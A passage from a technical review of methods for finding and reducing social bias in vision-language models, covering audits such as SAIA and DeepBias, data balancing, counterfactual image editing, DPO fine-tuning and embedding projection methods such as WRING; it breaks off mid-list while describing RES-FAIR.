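Parent and colleagues also tested how well the entities predict an image's rank. They trained a classifier to pick out the top 5% of images using only each image's similarity to 16 entities. The average AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used earlier for COCO) was 0.93 across six queries. The best alternative that worked on all six groups the images into clusters, and it averaged about 0.79. The AUROC is high partly because the same encoder produces both the similarities and the ranking. It also does not show that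 the associations are spurious, since a search for jewellery ought to favour bracelets.

The SPELUNKA paper acknowledges that the entities depend on the quality of the captions and that the method does not judge whether an association is harmful. SPELUNKA also audits retrieval, not written descriptions. If a BLIP caption wrongly puts a gun in someone's hand, SPELUNKA treats the gun as measurement error, whereas an audit of descriptions would aim to detect it.

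### An agent that runs experiments

An experiment with counterfactual images can show whether smiling faces rank higher for "good" because of the smile or because smiling people tend to be better lit, which comparing frequencies cannot show.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues automated this kind of experiment in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025). Their agent, SAIA, is a language model with tools for generating, editing and scoring images. Given a vision model and a concept, such as "teacher", it proposes a feature that the vision model may rely on. It then tests the idea, for example by changing a picture's background and comparing the scores.

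SAIA tests its conclusion by generating new pictures of the concept with and without the feature. If the vision model's scores don't differ as predicted, SAIA revises its explanation and starts again, for up to ten rounds. In one case, its first explanation was that a model relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears, but it then found that the highest scores went to pictures of children playing with the bears.

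SAIA found that CLIP's recognition of "teacher" depended on a classroom background and its recognition of "scientist" on a traditional laboratory. Neither association is offensive, but a search for photos of scientists that relies on the laboratory will tend to miss a biologist working in a forest.

Because nobody knows all the associations in CLIP, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues also built 130 test models with known ones. One was an apron detector that gave lower scores unless a woman was wearing the apron. SAIA's explanations predicted the test models' scores better than the explanations of a similar agent that did not check its conclusions. In a further test, SAIA found both features in four of five models that required two at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach. It found both in only one of five models where either feature was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the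 first.

SAIA did worse when the planted association reversed a familiar one, as in an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. The researchers suggest that the language model's learned associations limit the ideas it proposes and can lead to confirmation bias. This is a serious weakness in a search for unforeseen associations, because SAIA has the most trouble finding the least expected ones. SpurLens, which uses GPT-4 to list what usually appears near an object, has a similar limit.

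### Questions that adapt to the model

*DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for new questions instead of new features. A model may give no definite answer when asked directly whether an old person struggles with technology, but its answer to a less direct question may reveal the assumption that old people do. Every question offers "yes", "no" and an answer such as "cannot determine", which is always correct because the pictures never contain enough evidence to decide.

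One language model writes the questions and is repeatedly trained to favour the kinds that the target model gets wrong. A second language model then rewrites each question three times, guided by the target's previous answers. The table shows how often three models correctly declined to decide when the people pictured varied in age.

| Model | Original questions | After training the question writer | After three rewrites |
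|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 92.2% | 83.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.3% | 80.3% | 40.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 89.6% | 82.0% | 51.3% |

Gemma had the lowest score on the original questions and the highest at the end, so a good result on a fixed test may be a poor guide to how a model handles new questions.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also built a fixed benchmark from questions that had misled several of five open models. GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% on it, compared with 96.5% on the original questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.0%, compared with 94.3%. Human checkers rejected about 5% of a sample of the benchmark's questions, so flawed questions may explain some of the errors.

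A wrong answer in DeepBias doesn't always reflect a stereotype. When the question is whether someone committed a crime, both "yes" and "no" count as errors because the correct answer is "cannot determine". A model that answered "no" for everyone would score zero while treating all groups alike. Llama-3.2-11B scored only 12.9% on the benchmark and only 19.2% on the original questions, which suggests that it rarely chooses "cannot determine" for any question.

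The rewriting can also change what a question measures. One question originally asked whether the person had difficulty learning new technology. After three rewrites, it asked whether a volunteer at a technology class would expect the person to need more help than others. A model could answer "yes" because it correctly predicts the volunteer's prejudice.

### What each method needs and finds

| Method | What someone must specify | What the search supplies | What it tests |
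|---|---|---|---|
| So-B-IT | Groups and words | Unexpected pairings of the two | Image search |
| BiasDora | Groups | Words | Descriptions of generated pictures |
| SPELUNKA | Images and a query | Any feature that captions mention | Image search |
| SAIA | A concept | Features that change a score | Encoders and object detectors |
| DeepBias | Age, race or gender, and the kind of harm | Questions that expose a bias | Multiple-choice answers |

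Of these methods, only BiasDora examines free text about pictures, and it requires the groups to be named first. *Hide and Seek* (2026) studied written captions from ten models and scored 79 concepts by whether they leaned masculine or feminine, but that experiment covered only gender. None of these methods searches ordinary image descriptions without groups specified beforehand.

### Which associations are harmful?

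A wide search returns many associations, most of them harmless. The size of a shift measures how strong an association is, not whether anyone should object to it. An encoder's link between colour photographs and expensive televisions is mistaken but harmless, while a much weaker link between a group and crime could matter a great deal.

Captions that mention violence need to be checked against the image, because they may be accurate. Girrbach and colleagues examined model-written captions for images in LAION-400M and found crime-related words in only 0.1% to 0.3% of them, nearly three times as often for men as for women. They had trouble separating the model's bias from the content of the images. For example, pictures of people who looked Middle Eastern often showed armed conflict.

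DeepBias relies on a rule that its developers wrote to separate statistical differences from harmful judgements. For example, they class "women wear skirts more often than men" as a statistical difference and "a woman is less suited to leadership" as a harmful judgement. Their questions therefore cover only potentially harmful traits or behaviour for which the picture gives no evidence. The rule is clear, but it would exclude other representational harms, such as mentioning race only for people who aren't white.

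Researchers' intuitions about stereotypes can also differ from other people's. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people in the United States which of COCO's 80 objects Americans associate with men or women. Only 13 objects, including handbags and trucks, were called stereotyped by more than half of the people asked about them. Nobody chose keyboards or spoons, although earlier researchers had treated a model's links between these objects and gender as stereotypes. However, only 15 people judged the keyboard, so if one person in ten recognised such a stereotype, there would be about a one-in-five chance that none of the 15 would mention it.

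Developers who ask people how much an error harms them must still make a moral judgement about whose discomfort should count. In a further experiment with 300 participants, women rated errors that reinforced stereotypes as more harmful than errors that contradicted them. Men did the opposite, and they objected especially to errors that assigned items such as lipstick to men. Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that the men's reactions may reflect a perceived threat to masculinity or hostility towards transgender people, and argue that developers should give them less weight.

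Developers could have a language model sort the associations. Raj and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how biased each association was on a five-point scale, and people agreed with it 73.68% of the time on a sample of 500. An average can hide consistent errors. *StereoTales* (2026) compared models' ratings of stereotypes in text with those of 247 people in the UK. The models underestimated the harm of stereotypes about income, education, age and religion, among others. The gaps were small, between 0.13 and 0.31 points on a scale that went up to 5, but income and education were also among the most common subjects of the harmful stereotypes that models produced.

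A model's judgements may also favour one group's view. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that, without further instructions, language models used as judges tend to agree with white, college-educated annotators. Telling a model to answer as a member of another group moved its answers closer to those of some groups and further from those of others. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that 19 models rated African American English differently from standard American English for qualities such as anger and toxicity. It warns that comparing a model's labels with a small sample of human labels, as Raj and colleagues did, is unlikely to reveal such a pattern.

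People can make the final decision with a model's help, but they may just accept its answer. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for failures in shopping assistants. With help from AI agents, their success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of approaches. Participants were responsible for deciding what counted as a failure, but often accepted the AI's assessment with little change. An audit of image descriptions could reduce this risk by having people record their own judgement before seeing the model's.

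## Can changes to the data or the training remove the associations?

Developers who know about an unwanted association can try to remove it by changing the pictures and captions that a model learns from, or by adding training penalties that discourage the model from relying on the association.

### A penalty for guessing from the scene

*Women also Snowboard* started from Show and Tell, an older captioning model trained on COCO. The model described 34% of the women as men, but only 4% of the men as women. In one picture, it described a woman at a desk as a man, and a heat map showed that the word "man" depended mainly on her laptop.

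The researchers' method, the Equalizer, adds two penalties to ordinary training. For the first, they cover the person in the picture with a flat patch of its average colour. With the person hidden, the model should have no preference between the two gender words:

confusion penalty = | p("woman") − p("man") |

If the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.7 and "man" 0.3 because the scene is a kitchen, the penalty is 0.4. If it gives each word 0.1 and "person" a higher probability, the penalty is zero.

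The second penalty applies when the person is visible. For a picture of a woman, it is:

confidence penalty = p("man") / p("woman")

Probabilities of 0.2 for "man", 0.5 for "woman" and 0.3 for "person" give a penalty of 0.4. Probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.93 give the same penalty, because it depends only on the ratio of "man" to "woman". The model can therefore choose a neutral word without being pushed towards a gender.

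The researchers compared the Equalizer with two simpler remedies. One was to train the model on equal numbers of images of women and men, and the other was to multiply the usual penalty for errors on gender words by ten.

| Training | Women called men | Men called women | No gender given, women | No gender given, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.1% | 4.2% | 19.6% | 20.7% |
| Equal numbers | 33.8% | 4.4% | 18.5% | 19.7% |
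| Extra weight on gender words | 29.8% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Equalizer | 13.0% | 4.6% | 29.6% | 36.4% |

The Equalizer raised the share of women correctly described as women from 46% to 57%, so it did more than switch to neutral words. For men, the correct share fell from 75% to 59% with almost no change in errors, so it mostly replaced correct uses of "man" with neutral words. Its score on METEOR, which measures similarity to human captions, also fell slightly, from 25.2 to 24.3.

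Most of the improvement came from the confidence penalty. Used alone, it cut the overall error rate from 12.8% to 7.6%, while the confusion penalty alone cut it only to 12.4%. With both, the rate was 7.0%.

The surroundings still influenced the Equalizer's captions. The point in the picture that mattered most for the gender word fell on the person 47.5% of the time, up from 37.0%. "Person" includes clothes, so the method allows a dress to count as evidence. Among captions that mentioned both a person and a motorcycle, human captioners used a male word in 40%, the ordinary model in 81% and the Equalizer in 65%. The method also does nothing about stereotypes in the rest of the caption, which may explain its poor LIC score.

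### Why equal numbers are not enough

Using equal numbers of women and men made almost no difference in that experiment. To see why, suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of women and 3,000 of men, and a developer deletes two-thirds of the men's pictures at random, leaving 1,000 of each.

| Pictures with | Women | Men before | Men after | Women's share before | Women's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
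| A kitchen | 160 | 120 | 40 | 57% | 80% |
| An umbrella | 90 | 180 | 60 | 33% | 60% |
| A skateboard | 20 | 540 | 180 | 4% | 10% |
| Anything else | 730 | 2,160 | 720 | 25% | 50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 25% | 50% |

The totals for men and women are now equal, but a picture with a skateboard is still much more likely to show a man, and a picture with a kitchen is more likely than before to show a woman. Kitchens still appear in 16% of the women's pictures and 4% of the men's, so the association from gender to object hasn't changed.

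Smith and colleagues found the same problem in COCO itself. They took a sample with equal numbers of women and men, replaced all the gendered words in the captions with neutral ones, and searched the captions with a simple word-matching program. The program contained no information about gender, but the more common gender in its top 25 results still made up roughly 64% of them. Random selection would give about 58%, since small samples are rarely split evenly. CLIP's figure was also about 64%.

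A developer could instead balance each object separately, but combinations of objects can remain skewed. Suppose 10 men and 30 women appear with only a dog, 10 men and 30 women with only a couch, and 30 men and 10 women with both. Dogs then appear with 40 men and 40 women, and so do couches, but a picture with both is three times as likely to show a man as a woman. Balancing every combination quickly becomes impossible as the number of objects grows, and nobody has labelled features such as colour or the distance between a person and an object.

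### Balancing CLIP's training data

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 CLIP models to measure what balancing can achieve. Their algorithm gives each image-text pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which serves as its chance of staying in the dataset. It looks for weights that satisfy two conditions:

average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0

average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

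For gender, s is 1 if the pair shows or mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, and π is the share of women that the developer wants. The first condition fixes the overall share. The second fixes the share of women within a particular occupation, because y is 1 only for pairs that involve that occupation. The algorithm kept about 90% of the data.

The researchers also made a version that balanced gender against related concepts, such as computers and briefcases. Even if pilots are balanced by gender, a model might still connect cockpits with machines, and machines with men.

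One of the two kinds of bias they measured was a general preference for "man" or "woman", averaged over 8,000 varied pictures from ImageNet. Balancing the data reduced this preference, and including the related concepts reduced it further. The preference depended heavily on the data the model saw last, even if that was only the final tenth of training. A developer could therefore correct it with a short round of fine-tuning.

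Associations between gender and occupations were more persistent. They weakened gradually with more training on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. Including the related concepts made these associations worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend using balanced data from the start of training.

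Much of the bias remained after balancing. In a further experiment, the researchers repeatedly showed SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, one man and one woman and had it choose which one had a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation, the model chose the favoured gender on FairFace about 69% of the time without balancing and 65% with it, which narrowed the gap between the genders from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points. On a collection of more natural photographs, the share fell from about 64% to 60%.

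In the CLIP experiments, balancing improved image classification but made matching pictures with captions less accurate. The researchers traced both effects to the removal of pictures with people. Most classification tests contain few pictures of people, whereas more than 40% of COCO's pictures include them. The SigLIP models, which were trained on data filtered for quality, improved at both tasks with balancing. The share of COCO pictures with a correct caption among the top five results rose from 86.0% to 87.1%, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

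### Replacing the person in the picture

Image editing can avoid the problem of unlabelled features. If every scene appears once with a man and once with a woman, a model cannot predict the person's gender from the background.

Smith and colleagues built such pairs, called contrast sets, from COCO pictures of one person. They gave an image editor instructions such as "turn this person into a woman" and made 16 edits of each picture. They filtered out poor edits by checking whether enough of each edit's nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space were real photographs and enough showed the intended gender. Only 3,973 of 11,541 pictures had an acceptable edit for both genders, and the filter tended to favour simple scenes.

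The researchers used these pairs to measure bias, not to train a less biased model. Five CLIP-type models scored between 0.23 and 0.29 for gender skew on the original pictures and between 0.22 and 0.24 on the edited ones. The narrower range suggests that backgrounds caused some of the apparent differences between models. Training on such pairs could also pass on the stereotypes of the image-editing tool, which Smith and colleagues warn may give women pink clothes and men beards.

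Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (*Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, 2024) trained captioning models on edited pictures. They erased the people in COCO photographs and used an inpainting model, which fills in a missing region, to generate 30 versions of each scene with a man and 30 with a woman. Automatic filters then selected one version of each kind, based on how well it matched the caption and preserved the original objects and colours.

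They compared this dataset with two kinds of resampling. Over-sampling repeats pictures from under-represented combinations of gender and object, and sub-sampling deletes pictures from common ones. The gender ratio in the table is how often a model chose the more common gender when the people were hidden, divided by how often it chose the other, so 1 is ideal. An LIC of 0 means a model's captions reveal no more about gender than human captions do.

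| Training data | ClipCap: ratio | ClipCap: LIC | ClipCap: METEOR | BLIP-2: ratio | BLIP-2: LIC | BLIP-2: METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | 2.2 | 29.1 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 29.5 |
| Over-sampling | 3.2 | 3.5 | 28.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 28.7 |
| Sub-sampling | 1.4 | 4.1 | 28.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 28.3 |
| Original plus edited | 2.5 | 1.7 | 29.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 29.4 |
| Edited only | 1.3 | 0.3 | 28.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 29.3 |

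Training on edited pictures alone gave the lowest bias on both measures, the gender ratio and LIC, for both models, with little loss of quality. The LIC result is more informative because it covers the rest of the caption, whereas a dataset with equal numbers of men and women should bring the ratio close to 1 anyway. Both kinds of resampling made ClipCap's LIC worse.

Adding edited pictures to the real ones worked less well because it replaced one spurious correlation with another. COCO has more men than women, so most of the added pictures showed women, and the models could learn to associate traces of inpainting with women. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues tested this by inpainting a random body part, such as a hand, in the test pictures. For ClipCap trained on the mixture, this edit lowered the ratio of people called men to people called women from 2.5 to 0.8. For ClipCap trained on edited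 pictures alone, the ratio fell only from 1.7 to 1.6.

The edits were also less precise than the method assumes. Human raters compared 300 original pictures with their selected edits and judged the objects in or near the person's hands to be similar in only 57% of cases, compared with 9% without the filters. If a frisbee disappears from someone's hand but stays in the caption, the example could teach the model to hallucinate objects.

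### Removing the companion object

The same technique can break links between objects. After a frisbee was edited out of a picture of dogs, CLIP still chose a sentence about dogs sharing a frisbee. In *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Kim, Koepke and colleagues (2023) made 45,467 training examples of this kind from COCO. They erased one type of object from each picture, filled the gap by inpainting, and deleted the matching phrase from the caption. For example, "Two dogs fighting over a frisbee" became "Two dogs fighting over", which is ungrammatical but matches the edited picture.

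In the test, each model chose a caption for each new picture after objects had been removed from it. A choice counted as correct if it mentioned an object still in the picture and did not mention the missing one.

| Model and dataset | Fine-tuned on original data | Fine-tuned on original and edited data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| BLIP, COCO | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 60.2% | 61.4% |
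| BLIP, Flickr30k | 58.3% | 62.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. The caption CLIP ranked first for a COCO picture was right 65.5% of the time before and 65.6% after.

CLIP still reached 69.1% on the COCO test after training on pictures with a flat patch of colour in place of the object. Most of the gain therefore isn't explained by training on inpainted pictures that resembled the test pictures, which were also inpainted. The gains on Flickr30k may have been smaller because it supplied only 4,650 edited examples and its labels divided objects into four broad classes, compared with 80 in COCO.

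Kim and colleagues tested models that choose existing captions, so their results don't show how often a model that writes its own would still mention a frisbee that isn't in the picture. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) did use models that write captions in an older experiment, *Let there be a clock on the beach*. They swapped objects in the captions without changing the pictures, producing sentences such as "a fork is playing with a dog". They also gave the model a list of detected objects and changed that list to match the new captions.

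The share of UpDn's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 10.1% to 5.9%. The list of objects alone reduced it to 6.4%, so the swaps contributed only half a percentage point. For the newer AoANet, the list reduced the share from 9.1% to 7.1%, and the swaps reduced it further to 6.2%.

### Rewriting web captions

Developers can also replace the text that comes with web images. *From Pixels to Prose* (Singla, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes PixelProse, a dataset of more than 16 million images from three web collections, with new captions written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision. An automatic classifier flagged 0.13% of the new captions as toxic, compared with 0.75% of the originals. Insults fell from 0.26% to 0.06%, and sexually explicit text from 0.04% to 0.01%.

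The new captions average 106 words and the originals 19. A longer caption has more chances to include an offensive word, so the improvement per word is much larger than the sixfold difference between the rates.

For some images, Singla and colleagues also had Gemini say that certain things were absent. This could help because ordinary captions contain little negation.

The lower toxicity rate is weak evidence about stereotypes, because a toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag a caption that calls a woman in scrubs a nurse. Gemini's associations may have replaced those of the people who wrote the alt-text. Some of the old associations may also remain, because a random selection of the prompts included the original text to help with names. The figures also describe only the captions, not the output of a model trained on them.

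### Fine-tuning on counterfactual pictures

Most developers start from an existing model, and training a new one on cleaner data may cost too much. In *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several open models that write answers, including LLaVA, Qwen-VL and Bunny. They used SocialCounterfactuals, the generated pictures of people at work in which only the person's appearance changes.

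They argued that a balanced dataset is too weak a correction for a model that is already biased, and that it needs extra examples against the stereotype. Their method first measures the skew for each group and label:

skew = log (group's share of the people given the label / group's true share)

The method then multiplies the usual training penalty for each picture by e^(−skew). Suppose half the nurses in the pictures are women, but women make up 80% of the people the model labels as nurses. The skew is log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 for women and log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92 for men. The weights are then about 0.63 for a female nurse and 2.5 for a male one, so each picture of a male nurse counts four times as much as one of a female nurse. The method also uses pictures of under-recognised groups more often in training.

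The researchers tested whether the improvement carried over to three sets of pictures. The first was a held-out part of SocialCounterfactuals. The second was FairFace, which has real faces, and for which they used the same occupations as labels. The third was CMSC, which they had generated themselves, with 18 other concepts such as "weapon", "family" and "good student".

They report the average skew of the group that each label disadvantaged most. The next table converts those averages into percentages of the group's fair share. A figure of 20% means the group received a label a fifth as often as it should have, and 100% is ideal.

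| Model | Training | New pictures, same occupations | Real faces, same occupations | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | None | 13% | 6% | 20% |
| | Balanced pictures | 76% | 17% | 20% |
| | Weighted against stereotypes | 84% | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen-VL | None | 54% | 20% | 22% |
| | Balanced pictures | 71% | 16% | 26% |
| | Weighted against stereotypes | 77% | 40% | 49% |
| Bunny | None | 65% | 32% | 21% |
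| | Balanced pictures | 70% | 33% | 22% |
| | Weighted against stereotypes | 74% | 34% | 36% |

LLaVA improved greatly on pictures like those it had trained on, about half as much on real faces, and hardly at all on other concepts. Qwen-VL's gains carried over better, but only with the weighted method. Training on balanced pictures alone made Qwen-VL slightly worse on real faces.

Before training, LLaVA gave the most over-represented group a label about 4.4 times as often as it should have on the other concepts. After training with the weighted method, this fell to 2.1 times. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to these concepts, but it mainly reduced the labels that the model overused for a group and did little for the groups it overlooked.

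Accuracy on three general tests of image understanding changed little. The largest loss for these three models under the weighted method was about half a percentage point, and Qwen-VL gained 1.5 points on one test.

Cheng and colleagues asked the models for labels, with questions such as "What is this person's occupation?", so the results may not apply to open-ended descriptions. A model also scores higher on the measure if it spreads its guesses evenly, so one that assigns "nurse" equally to women and men would score perfectly even if it is only guessing.

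### Fine-tuning on preferred descriptions

Preference tuning can work on the description itself. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) sets out the usual form of the data, in which each example contains an image, an instruction, a preferred answer and a less preferred one. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses this penalty:

penalty = −log σ( β × [log r(preferred) − log r(rejected)] )

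Here r is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the original model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training can move the model from the original. Training lowers the penalty by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, applied DPO to stereotypes about disability. They first had 15 models describe the pictures in PAIRS, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt suggesting that the person might have a particular kind of disability. In their example, the neutral description shows someone working in a tidy, calm office. When the prompt mentions mental health, the model describes the same person as "withdrawn and tense" and the lighting as a sign of emotional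 strain.

A language model compared the two descriptions and found unsupported inferences in 25% of the descriptions by InternVL3-2B, 31% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 94% of those by Gemma-3-4B and 3% of those by GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o partly or fully declined to describe the person in 42% of cases. The language model was given only the text, so it could not check whether someone in the picture actually looked tense.

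For each of 1,045 COCO photographs showing one person, the researchers generated a neutral description and one that followed a mention of disability. Whenever the judge objected to the second description, they marked it as rejected and the neutral one as preferred. They then tuned InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B on these pairs.

Panda and colleagues report that DPO greatly reduced unsupported inferences, eliminated stereotyped and pitying language, and consistently did better than an instruction to avoid such inferences. But in the main test, the instruction had already reduced unsupported inferences to 2% for InternVL3-2B and 5% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and had eliminated stereotyped and pitying language. DPO could therefore have improved on the instruction by only a few percentage points, unless the instruction worked less well on the pictures used to test DPO.

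The preferred descriptions also came from a prompt that never mentioned disability. A model trained on them might learn to ignore information about disability altogether, even when a user has a good reason to provide it. The training pairs and the test both concerned disability, so the experiment doesn't show whether DPO also weakened associations with race or gender. The modest carry-over in LLaVA is a reason not to assume it did.

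## Can a finished model be corrected without retraining it?

Developers who can't retrain a model can still intervene while it runs. They can change the embeddings, the language model's internal vectors, how it chooses each word, or the finished text.

### Removing a direction from an embedding

Projection debiasing, which SPELUNKA's developers applied to searches for "good", assumes that a concept such as gender corresponds to a direction in the embedding space. Let b be a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction. The dot product v · b measures how far an embedding v extends along b, and the method subtracts exactly that part:

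v′ = v − (v · b) b

The result has no component left along b, because v′ · b = v · b − (v · b)(b · b) = 0.

Suppose an embedding space had only two dimensions, with higher values meaning "more female" on the first and "younger" on the second. If the query "nurse" has the embedding v = (0.6, 0.8) and the gender direction b is (1, 0), then v · b is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6b from v gives v′ = (0, 0.8), which is no closer to women than to men.

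Projection first became popular for word embeddings. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) compares it with subtracting b from every word's vector. Subtraction would give a neutral word a gender value of −1, making it strongly male, whereas projection leaves it unchanged.

### Finding the direction from text

A developer could find b by comparing labelled pictures of women and men. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, needed no pictures. CLIP puts texts and images in the same space, so they used the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". With these embeddings as the columns of a matrix A, the projection is:

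P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying an embedding by P₀ removes the part of it that can be written as a weighted sum of the chosen phrases' embeddings.

Removing a gender direction can remove far more than gender. In one test, phrases about hair colour and gender had a cosine similarity of 0.77 to 0.85, presumably in part because they all describe a photo of a person. If a vector has a similarity of 0.85 to the direction being removed, it loses 72% of its squared length (0.85²).

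Chuang and colleagues therefore calibrated the matrix with pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", which should become identical once gender is gone. They chose the matrix P that minimises:

‖P − P₀‖² + (λ / number of pairs) × Σ ‖Pz_i − Pz_j‖²

The first term keeps P close to the original projection, and the second penalises any remaining difference between the embeddings z_i and z_j of each pair. A formula gives the best P without training.

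They tested two versions of CLIP on two tasks. The first was telling waterbirds from landbirds, where the background can mislead the model. The second was telling blond hair from dark hair, where the person's gender can mislead it. The table gives accuracy for the worst-performing group.

| Method | ResNet-50: birds | ResNet-50: hair | ViT-L/14: birds | ViT-L/14: hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 75.9% | 45.3% | 72.8% |
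| Projection | 48.1% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| Projection and calibration | 74.0% | 82.2% | 68.8% | 76.1% |

Projection alone seems to have badly damaged ResNet-50's recognition of hair colour. But the published results for that test are identical to those for ViT-L/14 on birds, including the average accuracy, so one set may be a copying error. The gains from calibration don't depend on these figures.

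Chuang and colleagues also searched FairFace with ten neutral phrases. With one version of CLIP, calibration lowered the more common gender's share of the top 1,000 results from about 61% to 55%. With another version, the share stayed at about 61%.

### What projection damages

Projection can remove information that a user wants. *SANER* (2024) points out that projection erases gender even from "a photo of a female doctor", so a search for female doctors would no longer favour photos of women.

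Projection can also make a model less accurate. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) reports that on FACET, a set of photographs of people, projection lowered CLIP's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 59.2 to 47.8, while the average gap between genders fell only from 9.3 to 8.8. The results were better on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where F1 fell from 60.7 to 56.4 and the largest gap between groups fell from 30.0 to 24.4.

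One direction rarely holds all the information about a group, so *IndicFairFace* (2026) repeats the projection, training a new classifier each time to find the next direction, until the classifier does no better than chance. But removing each further direction may also remove useful meaning. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tries to limit this loss by putting back a neutral value along the removed directions, taken from examples whose group is hard for a classifier to identify.

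Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, identified a different problem. In the two-dimensional example, removing gender shortened the vector from 1 to 0.8. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the similarity between "nurse" and "young" rose from 0.8 to 1. They measure bias as the difference between an embedding's similarities to two groups, and prove that for any concept at right angles to the removed one:

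bias after = bias before × ‖v‖ / ‖v − Pv‖

Here Pv is the part that projection removes, so the multiplier is greater than 1 whenever Pv is not zero. It is 1.25 in the example. If the concepts are not at right angles, a further term can raise or lower the bias.

### Rotating instead

Gerych and colleagues' alternative, WRING, replaces the removed part with a neutral part of the same length:

v′ = v − Pv + ‖Pv‖ w

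The vector w has length 1, lies in the space spanned by the groups' directions, and is equally similar to each group. Suppose the query "nurse" has the values (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "male", "female" and "young". Projection gives (0, 0, 0.8), while WRING gives (0.42, 0.42, 0.8). After WRING, the query is equally close to men and women, and its length is still 1 and its similarity to "young" 0.8.

The multiplier may matter less for image search than the proof suggests. If a developer changes only the query, the multiplier increases its similarity to every image by the same factor, which doesn't affect their ranking. The ranking changes only because gender no longer counts towards it, which gives other features more influence. The multiplier matters more when a classifier compares several phrases with one image, because each phrase has a different multiplier.

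In tests on three versions of CLIP, WRING reduced the targeted bias and changed other associations less than projection did. The researchers measured the size of each change but not its direction, so their results show that projection is less predictable, but not that it usually makes other biases worse.

WRING's advantage was also uneven in a test of hair-colour recognition after debiasing for gender. Accuracy for the worst-performing gender rose from 72.8% to 78.9% with projection and 80.6% with WRING. But the accuracy gap by skin tone, which neither method targeted, grew from 5.3 to 6.4 points with projection and to 8.9 with WRING.

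### From embeddings to descriptions

Correcting CLIP's text embeddings can't change LLaVA's descriptions, because LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder. A developer would have to correct the image encoder or its output.

In *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) projected gender out of the image representations in three models that write answers. They then asked the models to choose between two occupations for matched pictures of a man and a woman. Changing the person's gender shifted LLaVA-1.5's probability of choosing a given job by an average of 23.2 percentage points before the correction and 22.4 points after it. The shift fell from 15.7 to 15.5 points for Qwen3-VL and from 16.2 to 16.0 for InternVL2. They were testing projection as a rival to their own method, but the result fits their point that bias in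 a model's internal vectors need not match bias in its output.

*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) also applies projection to image embeddings, but to reduce hallucinations. Its method finds the main directions along which text embeddings vary, then subtracts the image embedding's components along them. The premise is that these directions reflect patterns in the training captions rather than the content of the picture. Unlike the other projection methods, this one doesn't require anyone to name a group or a bias. But captions also vary because they describe different pictures, so subtracting these components may remove real visual information.

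### Adjusting the vectors inside a model

Interventions can also target one part of a model, and the best part to target may depend on the model's design. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) debiased the image and text sides of models separately. In CLIP, debiasing only the image encoder closed the gender gap on one test, while debiasing only the text encoder left a gap of 0.05. In PaliGemma2, a model that writes answers, debiasing only the text side reduced the gap to 0.01. These corrections involved further training, but they suggest which part a correction without training should target.

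*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) narrows the correction further by looking for the attention heads that carry the unwanted feature. Attention heads are the components that determine how much each part of an image influences the others. Applying projection only to the output of the selected heads worked better than applying it to the whole embedding.

Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, worked inside the language models of LLaVA and Qwen models. They asked questions such as which gender does a better job as a computer scientist, and counted "both", "equal" and similar answers as fair. Their method, RES-FAIR, works as follows:

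1. Record two vectors in each of the later layers, one before and one after the attention step.
2. Send each vector straight to the model's output stage to see what answer it would produce on its own.
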